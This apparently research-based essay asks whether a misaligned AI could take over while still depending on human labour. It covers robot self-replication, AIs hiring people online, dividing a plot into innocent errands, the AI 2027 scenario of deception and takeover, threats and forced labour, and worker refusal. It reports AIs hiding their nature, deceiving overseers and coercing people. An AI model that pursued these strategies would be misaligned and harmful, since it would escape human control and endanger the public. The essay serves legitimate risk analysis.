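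Binder assumes that production methods stay as they were in 2017, which he considers cautious. Many features of those methods, such as offices, drivers' cabs and payroll departments, exist only to suit human workers. In Part 3 he removes these, allows for cheaper equipment that wears out sooner, and lets the robots use older methods. A steel mill from 1947 needed many more workers than a modern one but less machinery, so it could make sense again if robots made labour cheap. With these changes, his central estimate of the doubling time falls to between four and eight months, though he is less sure of some changes than others.

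The assumption most open to challenge is that AGI would bring capable robots with it. Binder argues that an AI able to do every remote job could also control a machine, and that people have done skilled work through remote-controlled machines since the late 1940s. He doesn't think the machine needs a hand as good as ours, since amputees have farmed and welded with a split metal hook that has no sense of touch. This answers Lee's worry about hands better than his worry about breakdowns. Binder prices a robot body at $30,000. When he makes both the bodies and the computing ten times as expensive, the doubling time in the table's second row rises only from 0.9 to 1.5 years. But the prototype Lee has in mind costs a million dollars, over 30 times Binder's price, and needs repairs after a few days.

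The tables also record only what industries buy, so they can show how many dollars of equipment a chip plant uses but not whether anybody outside Taiwan knows the right settings. A commenter on *The AI Industrial Explosion* suggested that advanced chip production would be very hard to double every year and might hold back everything else. Binder replied that chips make up a small share of the equipment needed, so a growing economy could afford to spend much more on them. He admitted that he had not studied the question in detail and that the bottleneck might be hidden inside one of his larger industries. Spending more helps only if money can buy the missing skill, and Lee doubts that it can.

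Binder calculates a doubling time, but not when the doubling would begin. He says current systems are not close to AGI and that nobody knows whether it will arrive in 2030 or 2050. Someone could therefore accept his doubling time and still share Lee's median estimate of 50 years.

### From 50,000 robots to 50 million

Suppose the world has 50,000 robots good enough to build more of themselves, and an AI needs 50 million to replace the people it depends on. Fifty thousand is close to the number of humanoid robots shipped from January 2025 through September 2026, though those robots can't build others. Growing from 50,000 to 50 million takes about ten doublings, which would take about ten years if the population doubled every year, or about twenty if it doubled every two years.

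If the number of robots doubled every year, there would be only 1.6 million after five years, and half of the final 50 million would be built in the last year. An AI that relied on these robots would therefore depend on people for nearly the whole period.

The doubling also can't start until robots contribute enough to making other robots. Zaccone, Tunstall and Ausubel (2026), in *When will androids outnumber humans?*, separate robots that human-run factories make from robots that other robots make, and work out when the second kind of growth can sustain itself. In its simplest form, their condition is that

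r ÷ δ > 1,

where r is the number of new robots each existing robot produces a year, and δ is the fraction of robots that wear out or retire each year. (Their full formula lets r change as robots become more common.) If robots last five years, δ is 0.2, so each one must produce more than a fifth of a new robot every year. Below that, the population dies out unless people keep adding to it.

In the main scenario of Zaccone and colleagues, human-run factories alone produce a billion humanoid robots by 2050, an endpoint taken from a Morgan Stanley forecast. The number passes 50 million between 2036 and 2038. They stress that this is a scenario, not a prediction.

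Binder gets his much faster build-up in the same way, by letting the existing economy make the first robots. Suppose human-run factories make 5 million robots a year, while the robots double their own number every year. The world would then go from 50,000 robots to 50 million in about three years, instead of the ten it would take by doubling alone. Part 2 of *The AI Industrial Explosion* models the change industry by industry and projects 20 million robots after about four years and hundreds of millions after eight, if factories run around the clock. Energy takes longer to expand, because power plants are expensive and the economy already has so many of them. In his August article, Binder estimates that electricity generation would take about four years to double and about two more to double again.

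Even a small investment from the existing economy could be enough for a robot economy to grow quickly. In a simpler version of the model, investors put 13 per cent of national income into a robot economy, and total output doubles in about five years. If they put in only 0.1 per cent, it takes about twelve. Cutting the investment by a factor of 130 delays the doubling by only about seven years, because the robot economy keeps doubling and soon makes up the difference.

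Denain and Rivière estimate how fast human-run factories could reach such numbers if robots suddenly became useful at the end of 2027 and demand for them soared. They think the world could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and that 5 to 10 million is plausible. The main obstacles are the time needed to build factories and the supply of precision gears, which is now enough for only about 500,000 humanoids a year. So Binder's 20 million robots in four years is possible, but most things would have to go well.

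Making humanoid robots also takes a lot of human work. Denain and Rivière estimate that making 10 million a year would require around 20 factories the size of Tesla's in Texas. Building the factories would take about 40,000 people, and running them another 40,000 to 120,000, not counting the workers who make the gears and motors. Binder expects that more people might go to work in factories during the boom.

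Someone also has to pay for the automation. Edhan and Hellman (2026), in *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy*, point out that part of the money comes from workers' savings, which may shrink as machines replace the workers. They use "breakaway" for the point at which income from machines and AIs can pay for further automation by itself. Before then, robots might be technically able to copy themselves but still depend on human savers for the money. An AI could order the investment if it had already taken over, but not while it was still working within a market economy.

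An AI can therefore grow its robot population faster with more human help. If the population doubles every year, growing it with little help takes ten years, and people must let the robots multiply throughout that time. With a great deal of help it might take only four or five years, but hundreds of thousands of people would have to build the machines that replace them.

### What if people still had to do one task in 20?

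Binder doesn't think it would matter much if machines could do nearly all the work but not quite all of it. If people had to do one task in 20, he argues, production could still grow 20-fold before it ran short of workers, because the people freed from the other tasks could do the remaining one. By then AIs would probably have learned to do that too.

The sum is right if every task needs the same amount of labour. Suppose 20 million workers are split evenly across 20 tasks. If machines take over 19 of the tasks and everyone moves to the last one, 20 times as many people will be doing it. An economy that doubles every year would take a little over four years to grow that much. But the freed workers also have to be able to do the job and get to it. A van driver can learn to load boxes in a day, but might need years to learn to work out why a fab's chips keep coming out faulty, even with an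 AI advising him. Some of the remaining work would be in remote places like Lee's mine in Chile.

Economists call a task that holds back everything else a weak link. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, use a formula in which more of one task can only partly make up for less of another. With 20 equally important tasks and one convenient choice of numbers, it becomes

Y = 1 ÷ (1/y₁ + 1/y₂ + … + 1/y₂₀),

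where y₁ to y₂₀ are the amounts of each task that people or machines do, and Y is now total output. If each amount is 20, Y is 1. If machines do unlimited amounts of 19 tasks, their terms shrink to nothing and Y rises to 20, even if nobody changes jobs. But if the people doing the last task stop, its amount falls to zero and so does total output, however much the machines do.

So Binder can be right about growth even if people can still halt production. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, notes that damage to one weak link can cause great harm. His examples are AI-assisted attacks on the financial system or a virology laboratory, but the same reasoning applies to a strike.

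A partial strike would achieve much less. Suppose all 20 million people now do the last task and output has grown 20-fold. If 90 per cent of them refuse to work, the remaining two million can still produce twice as much as the old economy did. More than 95 per cent would have to refuse before output fell below its original level. An AI that would accept that level would need only one million workers and could recruit them from all 20 million people.

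If the last task that machines can't do takes rare skill, the AI would depend on far fewer people. If only 5,000 people know how to keep the chip-making machines running, they could stop production without anyone else's help, although the AI would also have only them to keep happy. A refusal to run a power station at night would affect the AI quickly, but if people refused to replace worn-out chips, it might have years to learn the job itself.

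Jones and Tonetti try to predict how long the last weak links would survive by estimating how fast American industries have automated their tasks since 1950. If AI continues the general pattern, economic growth reaches only 2.5 per cent a year by 2075. If the whole economy automates as fast as the computer industry has, growth becomes explosive, but not until around 2060, because the last weak links have to be automated first. These dates are much closer to Lee's forecast than to Cotra's. They may be too late, since no machine in the historical record could learn a new job by reading about it and practising. Jones and Tonetti also relied on ChatGPT to tell them which tasks machines took over and when, a step they themselves call heroic.

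Cotra expects a period in which nobody is sure whether AIs still depend on human workers. Robots would do most of the work, but people would still do odd jobs throughout the production chain, and it would be unclear how hard those people were to replace. Neither the AIs nor the workers could be certain what a strike would do.

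## Would people do the work without being forced?

An AI that needed 20 million workers might not have to threaten any of them. At $40,000 each, they would cost $800 billion a year, but their employers already pay most of that because the same power stations, mines and chip plants serve everyone else. The AI would have to pay only for work that nobody else wanted. It could also lie about what the work was for, rely on people who wanted the AI to succeed, or let everyone carry on as usual.

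### Hiring people for $25

RentAHuman, a website that opened in February 2026, lets AI agents hire people to do things that software can't. An agent can search for workers by skill and location, post a job and pay for it without human help. Within two weeks the site reported 539,000 registered workers, more than six times as many people as TSMC employs.

Mehta and Deshkumar's *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (2026) examined the 303 jobs on public view on 20 February. The median pay was $25 per worker, and more than a third of the jobs paid under $10. Programs submitted 99 of the jobs directly, without anyone filling in a form on the website.

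That doesn't prove that an AI decided to hire anyone, because a person can write a script that posts jobs or approve each job that an AI drafts. The busiest of these accounts posted 20 jobs, typically 28 seconds apart, and used "Claude" as one of its three names, but a simple script could have done the same. The figure of 99 could also be too low, because an AI operating a web browser looks just like a person in the site's records.

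The workers also had no reliable way to find out whether an AI was hiring them. RentAHuman labelled the employer as human in 300 of the 303 listings, including all 99 from programmatic channels. But the site exists so that AIs can hire people, so the prospect of working for one evidently did not deter many of them.

Mehta and Deshkumar give the total at one point as 50,953 applications, but their breakdown by channel adds up to 29,953. Either way, there were between two and five applications for each of the 12,049 places on offer.

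How much work the applicants did is much less clear. Only 37 jobs were marked "completed," and 35 of those listed no workers. One of the two researchers applied for a job following an Instagram page, followed it, and sent a screenshot as proof, but the employer never accepted the application or paid. So some employers may have closed jobs without paying for the work, while others may have closed jobs that nobody did. The study is good evidence that an AI could find willing people quickly, but weak evidence that it could get a job done through them.

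Most of the jobs were small. An account called Clawdia posted a job to hand a cold drink to a man at a door in Barcelona at exactly 19:30. Another offered $90 to design a robot shell, explaining "I need a body," and got 31 applications. An automated system offered to pay people to call a public library, ask about its opening hours and send the answer to a web address where software could collect it.

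### AI managers with human staff

The start-up Andon Labs has put AIs in charge of a shop in San Francisco and a café in Stockholm, where people do the physical work. According to *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026), the company signed a three-year lease on the shop and gave an AI called Luna $100,000, a corporate card and an instruction to make a profit. Luna chose the stock, prices and opening hours, commissioned a mural and hired the staff. The shop's attendants greet customers and restock the shelves (Axios, *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to*, 2026).

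The AIs had little trouble recruiting. Fortune (2026) reports that when the café needed a barista, its AI advertised the job, read the applications, interviewed candidates by phone and made offers without help.

They have had more trouble making money. Landymore (2026), in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*, reports that the café took in $5,700 in its first few weeks and spent over $16,000 of its $21,000 budget, though some of that may have been setup costs. By September the shop's $100,000 had shrunk to $60,000, according to an SFGate article quoted in Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) says that none of the company's earlier agents had made a meaningful profit, even with regular help from its staff.

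Any employee would have caught many of the mistakes, and employees often did. Mona, the café's AI, ordered 3,000 rubber gloves for a handful of workers and sometimes failed to order the bread in time. It also bought 120 eggs for a café with no stove. In the company's account, quoted by Willison (2026) in *5th May 2026*, Mona suggested using a high-speed oven, and the staff had to point out that the eggs would probably explode.

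Luna wrote an attendance policy and then lost track of it. One worker arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts before Andon Labs told Luna to look up its rules. Luna then recommended firing the worker, and people at the company reviewed the recommendation and carried it out. A clerk at the shop says it is "almost like I'm running the store," with the AI keeping a checklist. He sometimes ignores its instructions, but he calls it a decent manager because it is flexible about time off.

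An AI doesn't have to be a good manager if its staff will correct it. Mona benefited from the baristas' knowledge of eggs without having any itself, and an AI in charge of a chip plant could benefit from its engineers' tacit knowledge in the same way. But people who know the business well enough to correct the AI's orders may also notice when the orders become sinister. People can also cheat an AI employer. According to Slashdot, an AI-run vending machine went bankrupt after Wall Street Journal reporters talked it into giving away its stock.

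These trials are better evidence of whether people will take orders from an AI than of whether they would trust one to pay them, because Andon Labs legally employs all the shop's workers and guarantees their wages. But if a misaligned AI operated inside an ordinary company, the workers would also have a legal employer. The losses are also a poor guide to what the best AIs could do, since Luna runs on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which was not Anthropic's strongest model even when the shop opened.

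### Workers who don't know what they are helping with

Luna chose not to tell some of its applicants that it was an AI when it judged that telling them would hurt its chances of hiring them, according to daily.dev's *We gave an AI a 3 year retail lease in SF*, a summary of Andon Labs' own account.

An AI could hide much more by dividing up the work. Krook (2026), in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, imagines an AI that hires different people to buy a backpack, rent storage space and buy tickets for a big sporting event. Each errand is legal and ordinary, and the people hired have no way of knowing they are helping to prepare a terrorist attack.

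English law calls such a person an innocent agent. Krook illustrates this with an old murder case in which a man named Saunders gave his wife a poisoned apple. She ate part of it and, knowing nothing about the poison, gave the rest to their child, who died. The court convicted Saunders rather than his wife of murdering the child. Workers who suspect something and deliberately avoid asking may still be guilty, because the law can treat wilful ignorance as knowledge.

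When an AI plans the crime, there may be nobody in Saunders' position. The law doesn't recognise an AI as a person capable of criminal intent. If the AI went beyond a lawful request, its user didn't intend the crime, and its developer may not have foreseen it. Krook considers the liability of a user, an AI, a developer and a hired worker in each of five situations, reaching 20 verdicts. Only one clearly finds a party liable, a user who deliberately orders a crime. Ten depend on what the party knew or intended, or on negligence, and nine find the party not liable.

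An innocent worker has little legal reason to turn down a strange errand. Krook would change this by making users and hired workers strictly liable for risks that are common knowledge, so they could be guilty whatever they intended. People might then ask more questions. At present, odd requests don't seem to deter them. The median job on RentAHuman attracted 29 applications, but one for creating email accounts in bulk attracted 87, and one for help with the one-time codes that protect logins attracted 79.

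Dividing up the work helps less as a plan gets bigger. Suppose each worker has a 1 per cent chance of realising what is going on and reporting it, independently of the others. With n workers, the chance that nobody does so is

0.99^n.

That is about 90 per cent with ten workers, 37 per cent with 100, and 0.004 per cent with 1,000. So secret errands might be enough for a small crime, or for the one person with a beaker in Yudkowsky's story, but they could not support a secret chip industry.

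A large project would work better if the AI had less to hide. People who build data centres or make chips already know what they are making, so the AI would only have to deceive them, or their employers, about who would end up in control of the result.

### People who want the AI to succeed

Other people might know what they were doing and think it right. Krook describes Jaswant Singh Chail, who set out in 2021 to kill Queen Elizabeth II after long conversations with a companion chatbot called Sarai. When he told it he was an assassin, it said it was impressed, and it later assured him he would succeed. Police arrested him in the grounds of a royal residence, where he was carrying a crossbow. The judge concluded that the chatbot's encouragement was part of the reason he had gone there. But Chail was mentally ill and brought the plan to the chatbot himself, so the case shows an AI strengthening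 a man's resolve rather than recruiting him.

Affection is probably a more common motive than a shared plan. When OpenAI withdrew its model GPT-4o in August 2025, users who had grown attached to it complained so loudly that the company restored it for paying customers within days. A few people have also concluded that AIs should take over from us. Richard Sutton, a computer scientist who shared the 2024 Turing Award, argued in a 2023 talk called *AI Succession* that people should prepare for AIs to succeed humanity and not fear it.

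There are far too few believers to run the world's mines and power stations. They would matter more if the minimum human workforce, H\*, became small. If ten million people could do the work and only 1,000 were needed, one believer in every 10,000 would be enough, provided the believers had the right skills and lived near the machines.

### People doing their usual jobs

Most of the labour would come from people who had never thought about the AI. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) uses coffee to show how much people do for strangers. Farmers, agricultural scientists, shippers and baristas all contribute to a cup, mostly out of self-interest, and few of them meet the person who drinks it. Governments also depend on habit. Most people pay their taxes and keep the peace without an official watching them.

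An AI hiding on someone else's servers would benefit from these habits, but one that quietly gained control of a company would benefit much more. The company's electricity supplier would keep sending power, its cleaners would keep coming, and its chip manufacturer would deliver next year's order.

Routine can keep people working with almost no effort from an AI, but it is easy to break. People go to work because they expect wages at the end of the month, food in the shops and a safe journey home. An AI that wrecked the banks or released a disease would lose much of its workforce even if nobody called a strike. An AI that relied on routine would have to take control gently and keep ordinary life going until machines could replace the workers.

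### How people build their own replacements in AI 2027

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and three co-authors published in April 2025, describes a takeover of this gentle kind. It follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, whose AIs do more and more of its research. In 2027 the staff find evidence that the newest AI, Agent-4, has been deceiving them. In one version of what follows, the company slows down and replaces Agent-4 with a safer system. In the other, the committee in charge votes narrowly to keep using Agent-4 because a Chinese rival is only months behind. Agent-4 then designs a successor, Agent-5, that is loyal to Agent-4 rather than to the company.

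After that vote, the AIs hardly need to force anybody. Agent-5 gives excellent advice and makes both the company and the government stronger, so they trust it with more. In 2028 the United States and China set up special economic zones where AIs can build robots and factories with little regulation, because each country fears the other will get ahead. Many people lose their jobs, but the economy grows so fast that the government can support them generously, and most don't mind. The two countries then sign what looks like a peace treaty and hand its enforcement to a new AI, which the American and Chinese AIs have secretly designed to serve their own interests. Robots fill the zones, and in 2030, when people have become an obstacle to further expansion, the AI kills almost everyone with biological weapons.

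The AIs in this story have effectively taken over well before they kill anyone. In the meantime they depend on people to approve the zones, convert the factories and install the first machines. People do this for money, for national security, or because it is their job. By the time the AIs attack, H\* is zero.

At the end of 2025, Kokotajlo and his colleagues published a new forecasting model that put the full automation of programming about three years later than their original model had. By spring 2026 they had brought their forecasts forward by more than a year, because AIs had improved faster than they expected.

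The robots are the harder part of the schedule to believe. Denain and Rivière's more cautious estimate is that factories will be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030. That is too few to replace tens of millions of workers that year, unless superhuman engineers remove the bottlenecks, as *AI 2027* assumes they will. If the robots were built more slowly, the AIs would rely on people's goodwill for longer, and people would have more time to discover the truth.

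### Handing over institutions without a plot

The takeover in *AI 2027* depends on AIs with a secret plan, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could lose control without one. In their view, economies, cultures and governments serve people fairly well largely because they depend on people. In the United States, about 60 per cent of national income goes to workers, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of the economy. Firms therefore have to make things that people want, and governments have to keep taxpayers and soldiers reasonably content.

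AI could end this dependence gradually, through many separate decisions. A firm that lets AIs choose its suppliers can undercut a rival that waits for a manager's approval. A government whose neighbour automates its army comes under pressure to do the same. People stop training for jobs they expect AIs to take, which gives employers another reason to automate. Nobody coerces anyone, and each choice may be sensible by itself. Kulveit and colleagues stress that this doesn't require a "deliberate scheme or power-grab" by AIs.

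Kulveit and colleagues compare the likely result to states funded by oil. The rulers of such states rely less on taxing their citizens, so they have less need to give them a say, and a government funded by taxes on AI companies might be in the same position. It could use those taxes to pay everyone a basic income, but people would then depend on a state that no longer needed them. In the paper's milder outcome, people grow richer while they lose influence. In the worse one, AIs outbid them for land and energy until they can no longer afford necessities.

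This argument is more convincing for office work than for physical work such as maintaining the power grid. Analysts and officials can hand over their work as soon as the software is good enough, but line workers can't hand over theirs until there are robots that can do it. While people still do the physical jobs, they keep some of the leverage that Kulveit and colleagues expect them to lose.

Workers might gain bargaining power for a while if fewer people could do the essential work. When ten million people can do it and an AI needs only 1,000, almost all of them have to join a strike for it to succeed. If young people stopped training for these jobs and only 2,000 capable workers remained, 1,001 of them could stop the work by striking.

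Such a future also might not count as a takeover by a misaligned AI, because every AI in it might do exactly what its owner asked. But if a misaligned AI came along later, machines would already be running much of the world, and few people would still know how to run things without them.

### Odd jobs, scrutiny and second thoughts

The work on RentAHuman is very different from making chips. More than 90% of the jobs let people work from anywhere. An engineer who keeps a lithography machine running has years of training, has to be beside the machine, and already earns a good salary. If an AI hired her away by offering more money, it still wouldn't have the plant she worked in.

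But the AI might not have to lure her away. If it controlled the plant's managers, or a company that bought most of the plant's chips, the engineer would serve it by staying in her job. The difficulty for the AI would then be gaining that control rather than recruiting her.

Large projects also attract attention. Nobody could have built Microsoft's data centre in Wisconsin in secret, because any project of that size needs permits, lenders and a grid connection. Even Mona had to get a permit before the café could put seats outside.

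But officials have to know what to look for, and when they examine a data centre, they usually ask about noise, water and electricity, not about what its software might do in five years. Online marketplaces may ask even less. Mehta and Deshkumar saw no sign that RentAHuman was screening its listings, though seven simple rules they devised would have flagged 52 of the 303 jobs, with one false alarm.

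For the AI, perhaps the most serious weakness of willing labour is that workers can leave once they learn what they are working for. The earlier calculation treats each worker's discovery as independent, but a convincing leak could reach all of them on the same day, and they might leave together.

If word leaked that a hostile AI was already running their company, employees would quit only if they believed the leak and cared enough to give up their wages. In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a public statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. They and most of their employees kept building it, some because they hoped to make it safer than their competitors would. Such a leak would surely drive out more people than a general warning did, but it is much harder to guess whether nearly all of them would leave.

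A walkout would hurt the AI most if it came before robots had taken over most of the jobs. If workers began to leave before then, the AI could raise their pay, tell them a more convincing story, or threaten them.

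## Could an AI force people to do the work?

Schelling describes a scene from the film *A High Wind in Jamaica* in which a pirate captain holds a knife to a captive's throat to make him reveal where the money is. The captive says nothing, and the mate laughs. The captive knows he can't tell them anything if he is dead, and he knows the captain knows it too. The captain puts his knife away and tries something else.

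An AI that threatened to kill its chip engineers would have the same problem if it couldn't replace them. Suppose it needs 1,000 workers. If ten million people can do the job, it can kill one who refuses and lose almost nothing, so the others have good reason to believe the next threat. But it can kill only one and still have enough workers if just 1,001 people can do the job. Killing the experts whose strike would hurt the AI most would also do it the most damage, so it would have to threaten something else, such as their savings or their families.

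### Why compellence is harder than deterrence

Compellence needs a deadline, and a good one is hard to choose. An AI that wanted a power line repaired would have to give people enough time to do the work, but not so much that they could keep putting it off. Schelling adds that the side making the threat often has to keep the punishment going until the victim gives in, so it has to choose a punishment that it can bear for that long itself. An AI that blacked out a city to get the staff of a chip plant back to work might also black out the plant's suppliers.

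In deterrence, every day that people obey and remain unharmed makes the promise to spare them more believable. But a man who moves back a mile under threat can't tell whether he will be told to move back another. Workers would have particular reason to worry if the AI planned to replace them with robots, because they might expect it to keep its promise only while it needed them.

A demand for years of work is harder still to enforce. Schelling says that when compliance takes a long time, the threatener needs a pledge, a hostage or a threat it can repeat. When the British air force bombed villages to stop tribal raids, it also demanded hostages, apparently so that it could enforce its terms later without bombing again.

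Giving in to a compellent threat is also more humiliating than giving in to a deterrent one, because everybody can see it. China never had to admit that American threats had kept it from attacking Taiwan, but the Soviet Union couldn't plausibly say that it had been about to take its missiles out of Cuba anyway. This matters less if an AI threatens individuals instead of governments, because an engineer who goes back to work can tell her neighbours that she needs the money.

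The Cuban crisis also suggests that compellence is easier when the side making the demand can act first and then wait. President Kennedy put the navy around the island, which left the Soviet government to decide whether its ships would risk a collision. An AI that controlled people's bank accounts could freeze the accounts and let the pressure grow until the owners turned up for their shifts.

### How often do threats between states work?

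*Militarized Compellent Threats, 1918–2001* (Sechser, 2011) collected 210 cases in which one state demanded that another change something material and threatened force if it refused. It counted a threat as successful only if the target met the main substance of the demand, which happened in 87 cases.

| Type of threat | Cases | Full compliance |
|---|---|---|
| All | 210 | 41.4% |
| Challenger spent more on its military than the target | 163 | 36.2% |
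| Challenger did not spend more | 47 | 59.6% |
| Nuclear state against a non-nuclear state | 33 | 18.2% |
| No such nuclear advantage | 177 | 45.8% |
| Challenger mobilised troops or made another show of force | 162 | 50.0% |
| No show of force | 48 | 12.5% |

Sechser left out cases in which the challenger had already taken what it wanted. If a state occupies an island and then warns a neighbour to drop its claim, the neighbour can comply by doing nothing, so Sechser treats the warning as deterrence. An AI that occupied a quarry and told people to keep out would be in the same position.

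Earlier studies by Paul Huth and Vesna Danilovic found that threats to deter attacks on another country worked 59 and 50 per cent of the time, respectively. This fits the idea that compellence is harder than deterrence, but Sechser calls the comparison tentative because states may make the two kinds of threat in different circumstances. Successful deterrence is also hard to recognise, since the other side may never have planned to attack.

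Surprisingly, stronger challengers did worse. Sechser argues that a target has more reason to resist a powerful state, because giving in could invite further demands. People might fear this even more from an AI much stronger than them. Another possible explanation is that strong states get many things without threats, while weak states make threats only when they expect them to work. The percentages alone aren't enough to determine which explanation is right.

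Nuclear weapons don't seem to help much either. *Standoffs*, a chapter on nuclear coercion, examines more than 200 compellent threats and concludes that nuclear states succeed no more often than other states, even when they have nuclear superiority. It argues that using such weapons would have bad consequences for the challenger, so the threat is hard to believe when the challenger's survival is not at stake. In *Compelling with the Bomb*, Downes and Glaser (2024) find a 30 per cent success rate for nuclear compellence, and they expect that being able to do much more nuclear damage than the opponent helps in some crises.

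People might find a terrible threat easier to believe if it came from an AI that expected them to shut it down, because its survival would be at stake. This would help the AI more if it demanded to be left switched on than if it demanded ten years of careful maintenance, because carrying out the threat could kill the maintenance workers.

Sechser's 41 per cent comes from threats against governments with armies, mostly over territory or policy, so it doesn't estimate how often an AI's threats against workers would succeed. Workers are much less able to fight back, which might make them more likely to comply. But an engineer would have to keep complying day after day, whereas a government can hand over a province in a day, so threats might also be less effective against workers.

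### What occupiers got from industrial countries

Military occupation is a closer comparison, because an occupier often wants the conquered population to keep working. In *Does Conquest Pay?*, Liberman (1996) studied German occupations in both world wars, the Allied occupation of the Ruhr, the Japanese empire and Soviet relations with Eastern Europe. He concludes that ruthless conquerors can profit from industrial societies by suppressing resistance and making people collaborate. He thinks half the value of a committed ally's economy is a conservative estimate for a conquered one.

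France's payments to Germany during the occupation were some of the largest on record. Occhino, Oosterlinck and White (2006), in *How Occupied France Financed Its Own Exploitation in World War II*, calculate that they rose from 19.5 per cent of French output in 1940 to 55.5 per cent in 1943, and that the inflation-adjusted total was 111 per cent of a year's output before the occupation. These percentages are uncertain, partly because the output figures leave out a large black market. According to the Wilson Quarterly (2008), the published study concluded that this was probably the most an occupier can extract while leaving a state intact.

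After an initial period of looting, Germany demanded 400 million francs a day from the collaborating government at Vichy and let it decide how to raise the money. Vichy got about a third each from taxes, borrowing and newly created money, so Germany did not have to send a soldier to every French factory to collect it. The Germans then used the francs to buy French goods. A factory worker's job might have looked much the same as before, apart from the shortages and rationing.

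An AI could do something similar if it controlled a government. It would have to threaten, deceive or replace the leaders, but taxes and wages could keep everyone else working. France's economy shrank under the burden, though, so an AI that needed chips for decades would have to leave people enough to repair their machines and train their successors.

Brooks argues in *The Globalization of Production and the Changing Benefits of Conquest* (1999) that Liberman's cases make conquest look too profitable. An occupier can try to extract wealth only from a country it has beaten, so the sample leaves out countries that fought off an invasion, such as Britain in the Second World War. Those countries might also have been the hardest to exploit. Brooks also doubts that Eastern Europe was profitable for the Soviet Union. As late as 1988, a report put the Soviet subsidy to its allies there at $17 billion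 a year.

He also argues that conquering the most advanced countries brings less economic gain than it used to, because companies spread production over many countries and depend more on knowledge. An army that captured Taiwan's chip plants would still need Dutch lithography machines. Dispersed production would be less of a problem for an AI that controlled the whole world, because every supplier would be inside its territory, but the AI would still need the engineers' knowledge.

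### How much do forced workers produce?

Germany brought in about 13.5 million foreign civilians, prisoners of war and camp prisoners to work during the Second World War. Spoerer, in *Forced Labor in the Third Reich*, estimates that only 10 to 20 per cent were volunteers. Officials in occupied countries could cut off a firm's supplies to put its employees out of work, and reduce a family's food rations if one of its members failed to register for a job. When this didn't produce enough workers, they turned to conscription, and in the east to raids on villages and cinemas. Vichy France's own labour service sent more than 600,000 people to Germany.

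Most foreign civilians lived in camps without guards. Spoerer points out that they had nowhere to escape to, since their homes were under German occupation or on the far side of the front. Many who ran away were only looking for a more bearable job in Germany. If an AI controlled the whole world, its workers would also have nowhere to escape to.

Forced workers often produced much less than free ones. In *Did Firms Profit from Concentration Camp Labour?*, Spoerer (2020) collects estimates that camp prisoners were 40 to 60 per cent as productive as German workers in factories, and about a third as productive in construction. Firms also had to pay the SS for each prisoner, so he concludes that this labour was on average little or no cheaper than German labour. In *War, Coal, and Forced Labor*, Jopp (2021) estimates that prisoners of war in the Ruhr's coal mines during the First World War were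 32 per cent as productive as regular miners, and finds that violence was not a powerful incentive.

These figures reflect hunger and exhaustion as well as coercion. The SS and the firms that used camp prisoners worked many of them to death. By 1943, experiments had found that when Soviet prisoners of war got more food, their output rose by a larger proportion than their rations. A well-fed worker under threat might therefore produce much more than these estimates suggest.

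If the work was simple, an AI could also make up for low productivity by forcing more people to work. If each forced worker did half as much as a free one, a minimum workforce of 20 million would become 40 million, which is only about 1 per cent of the world's workers.

Some ways of organising work make coercion easier. German firms used camp prisoners on assembly lines, which Hachtmann (2010) describes as a "technology of domination." A line sets the pace and gives each person a small task, so an overseer can quickly see who has fallen behind. The head-mounted cameras and earpieces that Cotra imagines could bring this kind of control to work that doesn't fit on a line. Through them, an AI could tell a labourer at a remote mine to turn one bolt, then watch him do it.

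### Can a threat make an engineer careful?

The economist Stefano Fenoaltea argued in 1984 that pain is a better incentive for work that takes effort than for work that takes care. A frightened person may dig faster, but fear makes delicate work harder. A resentful person can also do it badly on purpose.

Chip making takes an unusual amount of care. Suppose a chip goes through 1,000 steps and each step leaves 99.99 per cent of the chips undamaged. The share that survives is

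0.9999^1000 ≈ 0.90.

If making chips takes 1,000 steps and each step leaves 99.9 per cent of them undamaged, only about 37 per cent survive. An engineer who let her machine drift slightly out of calibration could ruin many chips, and it would be hard to prove that she had meant to.

Constant monitoring would help the AI only if it understood what it saw. A camera can show that an engineer is at her machine, but not that she has noticed a fault and decided to say nothing. To tell sabotage from bad luck, the AI would need some of the tacit knowledge it was forcing her to provide. It could compare her results with her colleagues' and learn from every repair it watched, so its threats might become more effective as it needed her less.

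Governments have forced experts to do difficult work. Soviet police arrested the aircraft designer Andrei Tupolev in 1937, and he led a team of imprisoned engineers who designed the Tu-2 bomber. They lived far better than prisoners in labour camps and could hope for release if they succeeded. Many presumably also wanted their country to have good aircraft. So skilled people can work well in captivity, but we can't infer from this example how well they would work for a captor they wanted to fail.

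Having the designers in one place also helped the police. Chip production depends on people at different companies in Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and elsewhere. An AI that had already taken over could watch them where they were or move them. Before a takeover, an AI would have to threaten them in countries whose police could still protect them.

### What if people simply refused?

The French writer Étienne de La Boétie asked in the sixteenth century why millions of people obey a single tyrant. He pointed out that a tyrant has only two eyes and two hands, so his subjects must supply the others he uses to watch and beat them. He concluded that they would be free as soon as they resolved to stop serving him.

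The American political scientist Gene Sharp developed this idea in *The Politics of Nonviolent Action* (1973). He argued that rulers get their power from other people's labour, skills and obedience, and lose it if enough people stop cooperating. Even punishment depends on police and soldiers who are willing to carry it out.

It is hard to be among the first to refuse. Suppose a ruler can punish 1,000 people a day. If 500 refuse to work, he can punish them all, but if a million refuse, each has only a one in 1,000 chance of being punished that day. Everyone therefore has a reason to wait for others to refuse first. La Boétie also saw how rulers keep people from joining together. He described half a dozen favourites who control 600 people, who in turn control 6,000 more, with each group profiting.

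*Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011), by Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan, compares 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006 that tried to overthrow a government, expel an occupier or win independence. About 53 per cent of the mainly nonviolent campaigns succeeded, compared with 26 per cent of the violent ones. The nonviolent campaigns attracted more people, and large ones were more likely to persuade soldiers and police to change sides.

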